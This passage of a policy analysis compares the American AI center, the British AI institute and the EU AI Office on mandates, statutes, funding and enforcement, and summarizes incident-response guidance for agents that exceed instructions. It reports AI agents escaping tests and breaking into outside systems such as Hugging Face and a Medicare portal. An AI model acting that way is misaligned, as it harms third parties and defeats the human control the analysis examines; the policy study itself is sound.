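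The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget and no more than it had in 2024, when it had only two testing agreements. Transformer put its 2026 funding at about $15 million, or about a sixth of what Britain spends, by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. Transformer also noted that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the center, though the center may have shared findings that the companies did not publish. The center does not seem to lack talent, since its head of AI safety in July was Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI.

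The events of June support the case for a closer link. The center had tested a model that the government was about to block, but the people making the decision apparently paid little attention to its work. Britain also shows that an institute can have influence and still publish awkward findings, as the British institute did while its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also advising the prime minister.

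The critics still have the stronger argument, because the White House had reportedly interfered twice before the new arrangement, removing Burns in April and stopping the center's reports in June. An acting director who also runs another agency is poorly placed to resist a third attempt, and the bill Representative Jay Obernolte drafted to give the center legal duties is not law. The arrangement's informality is also a problem because, without a published order, outsiders cannot know whether the White House only hears about test results or can also change them.

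### Guidance on agents that exceed their instructions

In October the center and two security agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and hacked the website Hugging Face that summer. The document is the center's most important work on loss of control since Lutnick left that risk off its list of tasks.

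Under the agencies' definition, an "SI control incident" occurs when an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take, and in doing so breaks the limits its operator set on the task or the measures meant to keep people in charge. An attack that tricks an agent with hidden instructions does not count, because somebody did instruct the agent. Unauthorized payments, contact with strangers or movement of machinery can qualify even if no hacking is involved. A "near-miss" is an event that could easily have become such an incident.

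This definition covers the dangers that a narrow reading of "security" leaves out because they involve no human adversary. It also fits the British institute's accident with its own test agents.

The agencies recommend ten voluntary practices, in five stages:

- **Prepare:** Restrict what agents can reach, and build ways to stop them quickly. Train staff with drills.
- **Detect:** Watch for unexpected behavior, and check that the monitoring itself works.
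- **Respond:** Preserve the evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** Confirm that the restrictions hold before letting agents resume work.
- **Report:** Coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government, and inform the public.

The detailed advice is that developers should expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently, look closely at any route by which an agent could copy a model's weights, and bring in independent auditors. The main audience is organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. gHale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, singled out unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards, which are the kinds that government testers use.

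The guidance is weak on reporting. Developers decide whether an agent's actions were "significant", and the agencies left a common severity scale for future work. The guidance does not require developers to tell the government even about a serious incident. Trump had asked companies in September for "tremendous self-policing", and the guidance gives them good instructions for doing it.

NIST's cybersecurity program is also working on this problem. In November it published the findings of a May workshop with more than 400 participants, which covered attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse and malfunctions. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updated incident guidelines and clearer responsibilities for developers among the tasks ahead. This work might therefore continue even if the center lost interest.

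On 24 November the center released a draft guide to measuring uplift, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift studies are among the most direct ways to find out whether a model would help a beginner make a weapon, but they are slow and expensive. A shared method would make it easier to compare the results of the few that researchers can afford.

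### What the center has stopped publishing

The Associated Press wrote on 8 November that the center "has stopped publishing its research". That was too broad, since the center had released two assessments and the incident guidance after the reported order in June. The uplift draft followed on 24 November.

The reported order was narrower, covering only reports on models, but the July assessments don't fit that account either. Both concern Chinese models whose weights anyone could already download or would soon be able to. The center did not need a developer's confidential cooperation to test them, and unflattering results would not embarrass an American company. Officials may have made an exception for such models, or the pause may have been looser than the Journal's sources believed. The British institute co-wrote the Kimi K3 assessment and could have published its own results anyway.

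After Kimi K3, NIST lists no further model assessments by the center up to late November. The list is incomplete, since it omits GLM-5.2, but the gap is consistent with the press reports. Officials reportedly said in June that the center was waiting for the administration to carry out Trump's order, but that makes the gap hard to explain. If that were the only reason, the center could have resumed in August, when the Center for American Progress says the last required step was complete.

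The July assessments include scores for American models, but only for comparison with the Chinese ones. Five American developers have agreed to let the center test their models, but it has published no full assessment of any of those models since June. Americans who want to know what government testers found must rely mostly on the British institute or on what the developers choose to disclose.

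## Whether a law would have kept the institutes to their purpose

Neither the British institute nor the American center has a founding law. Their governments set them up by announcement in 2023. A minister can rename or redirect an institute that a predecessor created this way, or cut its funding, so one explanation for the institutes' drift is that the lack of a statute allowed it.

Peter Kyle changed the British institute's remit with a speech, and Howard Lutnick changed the American one's with a statement. Congress had no part in the American change or in giving the center its third name.

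The lack of a law makes an institute's purpose easy to change, but someone in power still has to want the change. The explanation therefore depends on whether a law would have blocked the changes and on why politicians wanted them.

### What a statute can and cannot do

A statute can fix an institute's purpose, so that a minister who wants to change it has to go back to the legislature. It can make the institute's activities legal duties and require regular reports, which force officials to put awkward facts in writing. It can give the director a fixed term, although American courts have narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal by the president. It can also let the institute hire outside the normal civil service rules, which helps it compete with AI companies for researchers.

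Money is harder to secure, because Congress provides it in two steps. An authorization is a law that creates a body or gives it duties, and often limits what Congress may later spend on it. An appropriation is a separate decision, usually annual, that provides the money. Congress can authorize $20 million for a body and then appropriate $5 million, or nothing. It can also fund a body that no law has authorized, as it did when it gave the center up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. In Britain, Parliament votes money to a whole department, and ministers decide how much the institute receives.

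Several older risk agencies lost their function even though they had statutes. A statute can't guarantee a good director or make a president fill a vacancy quickly. If a commerce secretary ignored a legal duty to report, a congressional committee could hold a hearing or threaten the department's budget, but outsiders would struggle to enforce the duty in court.

Putting a name in law protects it less than one might expect. Congress named the Department of Defense, but the department has used "Department of War" as a secondary title under an executive order since September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Trump's campaign for the term "Super Intelligence" has also reached agencies that Congress created. *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* (Dinner, 2026) describes NASA's rush to adopt the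 term in its communications and digital systems. When a reporter asked the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, in November whether an AI error might have grounded the country's flights, he first corrected the wording, saying "We call it 'SI' around here, remember," Hendrix reported.

### The failed bills of 2024

Congress could have established the American institute in law before Trump returned to office. On 11 September 2024 the House science committee approved the AI Advancement and Reliability Act, which would have created a center on AI to maintain American leadership in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024) lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the bill's supporters, along with the Center for AI Policy, the advocacy group that later criticized the British renaming.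 A Senate bill with a similar aim, the Future of AI Innovation Act, cleared committee that summer.

Neither bill became law before the two-year Congress ended on 3 January 2025, when unfinished bills expired. The House bill's record ends with the committee vote. Since leading developers and safety advocates both supported that bill, lack of time is a more likely explanation than organized opposition. The elections left only a few crowded weeks for other business. Later in September, the committee approved two more AI bills, and Representative Jay Obernolte was already promising to fight for floor time for one of them, according to Axios' *House Science advances two AI bills* (2024). Trump's victory that November probably reduced the House bill's chances further, because it gave Republicans little reason to hurry a Biden-era institute into law.

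### Obernolte's second attempt

Obernolte, a California Republican, tried again in 2026. The government technology news site MeriTalk reported that he wanted to make the center's work permanent, as a bipartisan taskforce he had co-led in the previous Congress had recommended. On 18 June, he introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with one Democrat, Valerie Foushee, and three other Republicans. Its official title is close to that of the 2024 bill but omits the words "robustness, resilience, and safety".

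The committee approved the bill by 29 votes to none on 25 June. The bill would rename the center the Center for AI Security and Innovation, although one clause of the version the drafters took to the committee still has "Center for AI Standards and Innovation", apparently by mistake. The administration has since changed the name again, so if the bill passes as written, the center will get its fourth name in about three years.

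The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice the most the center could receive in 2026 and about a quarter of the British institute's budget. Obernolte called his own bill's figure "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that he then withdrew the amendment, conceding that nobody yet knew how much the center needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored more money but did not want to put the bill's progress at risk. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, withdrew an amendment that would have covered the repayment of loans, which mattered because the center has relied partly on a loan.

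Obernolte also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on specialist hiring. Under the bill, the commerce secretary could hire as many ordinary staff as needed, but only 15 technical experts outside the usual hiring rules, at up to the vice president's salary. The British institute has more than 100 technical staff.

Even this protection would be temporary, because the law would expire five years after enactment. If it passed in December 2026, the center would lose its legal basis about three months into the last year of authorized funding.

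### Catastrophic risk in the text

The bill mostly turns the existing security mandate into law. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version that went to the committee, requires the director to evaluate and improve the security of powerful AI systems and try to reduce their misuse. It lists seven threats, including jailbreaks, tampering and hidden instructions in the material a model reads, and nearly all involve an attacker. The director must also set up a process for voluntary testing agreements, covering risks such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. This is slightly broader than Lutnick's list, which omits radiological and nuclear weapons. The text does not contain the words "safety" or "catastrophic", or mention loss of control.

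The committee restored part of that subject by voice vote. George Whitesides, a California Democrat, won an amendment that would make the center assess trends in autonomous AI research and development, according to the House Science Committee. This is close to the recursive self-improvement that the British institute's directors warned about in November. Other amendments added research on interpretability and standards for AI agents. Whitesides's amendment is probably the bill's most important provision on loss of control, since Lutnick's list contains nothing like it. A director could rely on it to study loss of control, but could probably also satisfy it with a short survey of trends.

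The bill is weakest on publication and independence. The director "may" publish evaluations but doesn't have to. Nobody may publish information that a developer has shared unless the developer consents, and no federal, state or local government may use that information to regulate the developer. Lawyers could argue over whether the center's own test results count as shared information. If the results do count, each developer could block publication of unfavorable ones about its own models. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, who would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal. The center would have no power to regulate.

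Some of the bill's less prominent clauses are better. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convened on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The commerce secretary would report to Congress every year on the center's budget, priorities and any staff shortages, and on new AI capabilities that could affect national security. The bill also omits Lutnick's instruction to resist foreign regulation, and it would let the center exchange staff with similar institutes abroad, except in adversary countries.

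### The wider framework, and where the bills stood in December 2026

On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had released a much more ambitious draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), it would write the center into law and override state AI regulation for three years. It would also give the center a substantial role in enforcement. Frontier developers would have to publish safety reports before releasing new models and report accidents to the center, which would license outside auditors to examine the developers. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* put the penalty at $1 million per violation, a small sum for the leading companies.

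Some in the industry disliked the draft's audits and demands for data, while a safety group told reporters that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

On 23 July Obernolte introduced part of it separately as the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin among the cosponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the act's requirements, which depend on a developer's size and include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would do more about catastrophic risk than the bill on the center, because it would put duties on the companies that build the models.

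None of these proposals had become law by early December. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Around the same time, some House Democrats asked the speaker, Mike Johnson, to postpone a recess until the House had passed safeguards on AI (CBS News, *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*, 2026). No outlet appears to have reported a floor vote on the center's bill since then. The bill will die when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

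But support in the House may be growing. On 19 November, 26 members, seven of them Republicans, launched a caucus to refine AI safety bills and bring them to the floor. Whitesides, one of its three chairs, named "loss of control over advanced systems" and catastrophic misuse among the caucus's concerns (Wheatley, 2026, *Lawmakers form bipartisan caucus to create meaningful AI safety legislation*). If Congress has to start again in January, the caucus could try to add loss of control to the center's legal duties.

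### The British promise

Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election on a manifesto that promised binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models. That November Kyle told a Financial Times conference that the government would legislate within about a year. The bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, with its own leadership and some independence from ministers.

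Three months later he renamed the institute, but the bill never came. Cavanaugh and Camilleri noted in November 2026 that giving the institute a right to demand models would still require legislation.

The government has chosen a narrower approach. On 12 October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, still before Parliament, that are meant to protect organizations from AI-powered threats and "loss-of-control" risks. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that the changes would cover the reporting of serious incidents and near misses, and make sure that someone can review them properly. The institute will also help develop ways to contain AI agents that cause harm.

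These changes could put loss of control into British law before the United States does. But nothing Narayan announced would give the institute a statutory purpose or a right to test models before release. Carla Baker of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks pointed out that mandatory reporting will depend on which organizations it covers and what counts as an incident. She also wanted companies to monitor their agents as they run, because companies can't report incidents they haven't noticed. An OpenAI agent had got into Australia's Medicare portal, and it took months for anyone to detect and disclose the intrusion.

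A founding statute would also be easier to change in Britain than in the United States. A government with a solid majority in the House of Commons can usually amend an act, so a statute would mainly force ministers to explain the change in public and win a vote. That would still have had some value in February 2025, when ministers ruled out work on bias without asking Parliament. The European Union and South Korea did legislate, the former through its AI Act and the latter through its own law.

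### Which changes a law would have stopped

The lack of a statute can't explain why the British institute has done so much better than the American center, because neither had one. The British institute has grown and kept publishing on loss of control. The center has stayed small and lost two directors, and according to press reports it has also lost its freedom to publish assessments. But it did survive the change from Biden to Trump without a law to protect it.

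A more direct test is to suppose that Obernolte's bill, with the committee's amendments, had been in force since 2024.

| Change at the American center | Would the bill have prevented it? |
|---|---|
| New names in 2025 and 2026 | The legal name, yes; everyday usage, perhaps not |
| Removal of autonomy from the list of risks | Only in part, through Whitesides's amendment |
| Departures of Collin Burns and Chris Fall | No |
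| Reported pause in publishing assessments | Probably not, since publication is optional |
| Small part in the decision to block Anthropic's models | Perhaps, if officials had followed the law |
| Budget of about $10 million | No |

The bill would have had little effect on the changes that did the most harm. Congress could write a stronger one that named loss of control as a risk to test for and required the center to publish a summary of each evaluation by a fixed date. Under such a law, the reported order to stop publishing would have been illegal unless Congress changed the law first.

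The worst interruption to the British institute's work came in September 2026, when the White House intervened in its access to new models. A law requiring companies to submit frontier models for testing before selling them in Britain might have protected that access, because it would have given developers a reason to refuse the White House. A statement of the institute's purpose would not have. For an institute that depends on access, the power to require testing matters more than a secure name.

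### Other explanations for the drift

The threat from hackers is real and explains much of what happened in 2026. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) describes the June executive order as an attempt to balance fear of catastrophic cyberattacks against a policy of promoting innovation. But the strongest evidence of the threat, such as Mythos Preview's results, came in 2026, too late to explain the first two renamings. Kyle and Lutnick may have anticipated the threat, but models getting better at hacking was no reason for Lutnick to drop autonomy, since an agent that hacks outsiders without instructions is also a cyber threat.

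Competition with China explains more of the American mandate, including the evaluations of adversaries' models. According to International Business Times' *Trump Expands On Plans For New Superintelligence Force* (2026), Trump's Super Intelligence Force, led by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, seems more concerned with American dominance than with regulation. But the 2024 bill also aimed at American leadership and mentioned safety in the same sentence, so rivalry with China did not force anyone to choose between leadership and safety.

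Industry pressure clearly affected at least one decision. A draft of the June order called for 90 days of early access, but companies argued that this would slow their products down, and the final version allowed only 30, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. When the White House announced an accord with the industry in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). However, several of the biggest developers had wanted the institute written into law in 2024. The industry's influence better explains why these bodies have so little power than why they dropped "safety" from their names.

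Elections best fit the timing of the name changes. Kyle renamed the British institute seven months after Labour took office, and Lutnick renamed the American one less than five months after Trump took office. Nextgov took the American change as a sign of the new administration's preference for innovation. Elections explain less about the direction Britain took, since the winning party had promised stricter rules. They also don't explain why Trump's officials expanded testing in May 2026, when there had been no election since the renaming.

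A founding law best protects a body's purpose after an election, because a new government has to win over the legislature before it can change that purpose. It gives much less protection when the legislators themselves have changed their minds. For example, the House committee that approved a center for AI "safety" in 2024 voted unanimously for one devoted to "security" in 2026.

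## The EU AI Office: a regulator with a legal duty to address systemic risk

The EU AI Office can demand documents from an AI developer, inspect its models and fine it for refusing. Neither the British institute nor the American center can do any of this. The Office's powers come from the AI Act, a law the European Union adopted in 2024. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, which set it up in January of that year. How the law has fared gives reason to doubt that a similar one would have kept the other two bodies to their purpose.

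### Which models the rules cover

The Act sets rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and can be built into other companies' products. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually qualifies if its developer trained it with more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate language, images or video. Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable models. The harm may be to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread widely through products that use the model. This definition is broader than catastrophic risk, and might cover a model that discriminated against millions of job applicants.

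The European Commission's text of *Article 51* gives two ways for a model to enter the stricter category. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs there. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission says the criteria include the model's test results, number of users and access to tools.

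The threshold is a tenth of the one in Joe Biden's 2023 executive order, so it covers more models. It is still a crude measure, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation. The Commission must update the threshold when necessary, and it can designate smaller models in case the threshold misses a dangerous one.

Developers of models with systemic risk have four main duties under *Article 55*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces:

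- test the model with up-to-date methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that come from developing the model
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Office "without undue delay"
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers

Developers who release their weights for free have the same four duties as those who sell access.

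### The Code of Practice

Article 55 takes up less than a page and leaves unclear how much testing is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and persuade the Commission that its own way of complying is adequate.

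Under the safety and security chapter, every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The chapter defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Each signatory writes a framework setting out how much risk it will accept and what it will do as its models become more dangerous. It then sends the Office a report on each new model, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

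Companies therefore still choose their own thresholds, as they did in the safety policies that METR studied. But they must now justify those thresholds to a regulator that can reject the justification.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which matters most here, and Meta did not sign any part of the Code.

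The Act's articles don't name loss of control. A recital, an introductory paragraph that explains the law but imposes no duties, mentions problems of control, and the Act's definition of systemic risk is broad enough to cover them. The explicit commitment to assess loss of control is in the Code, which officials could revise without going back to the European Parliament.

### One model, from training plan to fine

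Suppose an American company with a worldwide turnover of €4 billion a year plans to train a model called Heron with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, five times the threshold.

Under Article 52, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that Heron will cross the threshold. If training takes 100 days at a steady pace, Heron crosses the threshold on day 20, but the company can't wait until then. A recital reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman notes that developers allocate computing power in advance, so they know early how much they will use. The company can argue that Heron is less capable than its training suggests. If the Commission disagrees, the stricter duties apply from the moment Heron met the threshold.

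**Risk assessment (Article 55).** The company's testers find that Heron is very good at hacking. The company adds filters, writes up the results for the Office and releases the model in Europe. It doesn't need permission for the release, because the Act is not a licensing system.

**Incident reporting (Article 55).** Three months later, an agent running on Heron breaks into a Belgian medical supplier's network, although its user had asked only for a price comparison. The company behind Heron must report this to the Office. If it signed the Code, it must send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that Heron was involved.

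**Information request (Article 91).** The Office finds that the report lacks detail and asks for the records of Heron's tests. A false or misleading answer is itself grounds for a fine.

**Evaluation (Article 92).** If the documents don't settle the matter, the Commission can examine Heron or appoint outside experts to do it. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request access to the weights, the source code, and the servers that host the model, as well as any access that the company gives its own employees. The company may also have to switch off its logs so that it can't see what the evaluators are testing. When the Commission chooses experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous year.

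**Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93).** Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission can tell the company to reduce a systemic risk if the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about it. It can also tell the company to restrict, withdraw or recall Heron. These are legally "requests", but the company risks a fine if it ignores one. The Office may first hold a formal dialogue with the company, and the Commission can make any promises the company offers there legally binding. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening a case if the evidence at first sight points to a breach.

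The Commission can impose **a fine under Article 101** of up to 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. For Heron's developer, the maximum is €120 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and give it at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings. The Commission normally has five years from the breach to impose a fine.

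The process would work less well if Heron were an open-weight model. The Commission could stop the developer from distributing it, but could not recall copies people had already downloaded. Almost all of the protection would then have to come from what the developer does before release, when the Office has the least influence.

### A year of duties without enforcement

Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. During that first year, the Office treated companies that had signed the Code as acting in good faith even if they had not yet fully implemented it. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

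*EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would rely on alerts from the Scientific Panel during the gap. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, and can lead to an information request or an evaluation. But when the Commission announced the start of enforcement, in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026), it said the panel had "recently held its first meeting". That was on 30 July 2026, three days before the gap closed, so the panel can't have done much to fill it.

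OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face that same July. Gao (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the hack from a company blog post. If he was right, the incident exposed a weakness in the reporting duty, which had been law for almost a year. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller European technology companies, told Soares that Europe's response had been "silence".

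### What the Office has done with its powers

The Office acted fairly quickly once it had the power to. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Commission did not name the recipients. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers had not received a request because officials were already in close contact with them, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

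On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that it was "high time" for developers to get their models under control, and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, thought this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with real incidents.

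The next month the Office used its powers on the two companies behind the best-known incidents. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Office was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic because one of its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*), whereas a voluntary institute could only have asked again.

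Virkkunen has said that the Office's requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether developers test models in environments the models can't escape. On 9 October the Scientific Panel held a special meeting about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

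By early December the Commission had not opened formal proceedings against either company. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission might do so that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that officials were assessing the replies. The Office has not publicly fined a developer or ordered a recall, which is unsurprising after four months, since European regulators often take years over a large case.

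### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The two cases could fail on a point of law. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The agents at OpenAI and Anthropic escaped during tests, so lawyers have questioned whether the Office has any authority over what happened.

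There are good arguments on the other side. Article 55 tells developers to assess risks that "may stem from the development" of their models, wording that would have very little effect if development were entirely exempt. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment. The Commission's guidelines also treat a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for work essential to a product it sells. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of the OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. Customers were already using Sol, so the exemption is a much weaker defense for it.

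The case for exemption seems strongest for a model that has never left the laboratory. That is unfortunate, because developers often test such models with fewer safeguards, and a system capable of escaping human control could do so long before anyone offered it for sale. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. If the court reads the exemption broadly, the AI Office will have little authority over one of the most dangerous stages of development.

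More cases are likely to test this. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, as Soares (2026) reported in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.

### The Office beside the voluntary institutes

| | EU AI Office | British institute | American center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | Systemic risk, set in law; loss of control named in the Code | Set by ministers; includes loss of control | Set by the commerce secretary; loss of control not listed |
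| Powers over developers | Can demand information and access, restrict models and impose fines | None | None of its own |
| Position in government | Part of the European Commission | Part of a ministry | Part of NIST, with informal reporting to the White House |
| Staff or money | 145 staff, 38 of them in the safety team | More than 100 technical staff; £66 million a year | About $10 million a year |
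| Models before release | Early notification, but no guaranteed test | Tests under voluntary agreements | Tests under voluntary agreements |

The Office clearly has stronger powers than the British institute, but it is probably behind on testing. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff across six teams, including 38 in safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. Not all of the 38 will be engineers, but even if they were, Britain would have more than twice as many technical staff. The British institute has also been publishing evaluations of frontier models since 2024.

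The Commission has asked for 38 more posts, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported that the new posts would go to the safety and compliance teams, bringing their combined staff to about 110 people. The Office can also hire outside experts and draw on the Scientific Panel, whose members include Yoshua Bengio and several people who test models professionally. These experts would help with a single investigation, but they are a poor substitute for permanent staff who test every important model and know how the previous one behaved.

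The Office has less of an advantage in early access than the law suggests. It should hear about a powerful model before training ends, earlier than a tester who receives the model days before launch, but hearing about a model is not the same as testing it. When Anthropic's Mythos alarmed governments in the spring of 2026, the British institute tested it and published the results. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that the EU depended on an offer of access that Anthropic had made to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Virkkunen said at the time that access would become mandatory, "where necessary", only in August.

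The Act still doesn't give the Office a regular opportunity to test models before launch. If the White House asked American companies to keep new models from the Office for a few weeks, as it reportedly did with the British testers, the companies could comply without breaking European law unless the Commission had already demanded access. After such a demand, a company that sells in Europe would have a strong reason to refuse the White House. A company could also keep its model out of Europe, and the Act would then give the Office very little power over it.

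The public may also learn less from the Office than from the British institute. The Act requires officials to keep what they obtain from developers confidential, including trade secrets, which is reasonable in an investigation that might end in a fine. The British institute, by contrast, has published a report on how well Mythos can hack.

### Pressure on the Office

The Office is a function of the Commission, not an independent agency, and the Act defines any reference to it as a reference to the Commission. *Article 88* gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the Office, but leaves it free to organize itself as it likes. The people who test a model may therefore recommend a recall, but the decision rests with politicians, who must also consider trade, defense and relations with Washington.

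The US is openly putting pressure on the EU. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law on competition in digital markets, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with "a very big price", Soares reported. It is mildly encouraging that the Commission went ahead with the fine, since it must have expected such a reaction. But nearly all the developers it would investigate under the AI Act are American, and each new case gives Trump another grievance.

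The Office also has the job of promoting European AI. It recently invited European AI companies to present their products to a network of hubs that help businesses adopt digital technology. Its new scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, a specialist in the safety and control of AI systems, will advise on "innovation and adoption" as well as on testing. This isn't a recent change, since the Office has had both jobs since it opened, and the staff who test models work in a separate team from those who promote them. The conflict of interest is still much like the one in Britain's technology department. It may be worse in one respect, because if the Office ever has to investigate Mistral, Europe's best-known developer, it will be investigating a company the Commission badly wants to succeed.

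Security is also getting more attention in Brussels. In July Virkkunen presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI, and warned that AI can produce working attacks in minutes or hours (*Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI risk nonprofit, agreed that cyber risks were a sensible place for enforcement to start. But she told Soares that regulators should not neglect biological risks or loss of control just because neither had yet produced a visible "warning shot".

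### What survived the digital omnibus

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a simplification package known as the digital omnibus. The Commission had argued that consultations with companies and others in 2025 had revealed problems in implementing the law. The main change postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. The rules for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover were postponed from August 2027 to August 2028. The package also banned, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

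The omnibus barely changed the rules on systemic risk. The Commission's official text highlights every passage the omnibus changed, and it highlights nothing in Article 51, which sets the threshold and other rules for classifying models, or in Article 93, which contains the power to recall a model. Enforcement began on the date legislators had chosen in 2024.

In both Britain and the EU, politicians who wanted growth gave up or delayed work on everyday harms such as discrimination, but kept the work on the most severe risks. Peter Kyle ruled out work on bias in a speech, whereas the Commission could move a deadline only in public and with the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states' governments.

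So far, the law has prevented drift in the Office's mandate on catastrophic risk. It did not protect the high-risk rules in the same way, because the legislators themselves wanted to delay them. They could also delay Article 55 in a future package.

The Office could also drift without any change to the law. Nearly all of its powers are discretionary (the Commission "may" use them), and nothing compels it to open a case against a powerful American company. Touzet expected the first three to six months of enforcement to "set the tone for years", and the decision on OpenAI and Anthropic will probably fall within that period. If the Commission drops the cases, it should publish its legal reasoning. Otherwise, outsiders won't be able to tell whether the research exemption or the threat from Washington stopped it.

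## Institutes in other countries and their international network

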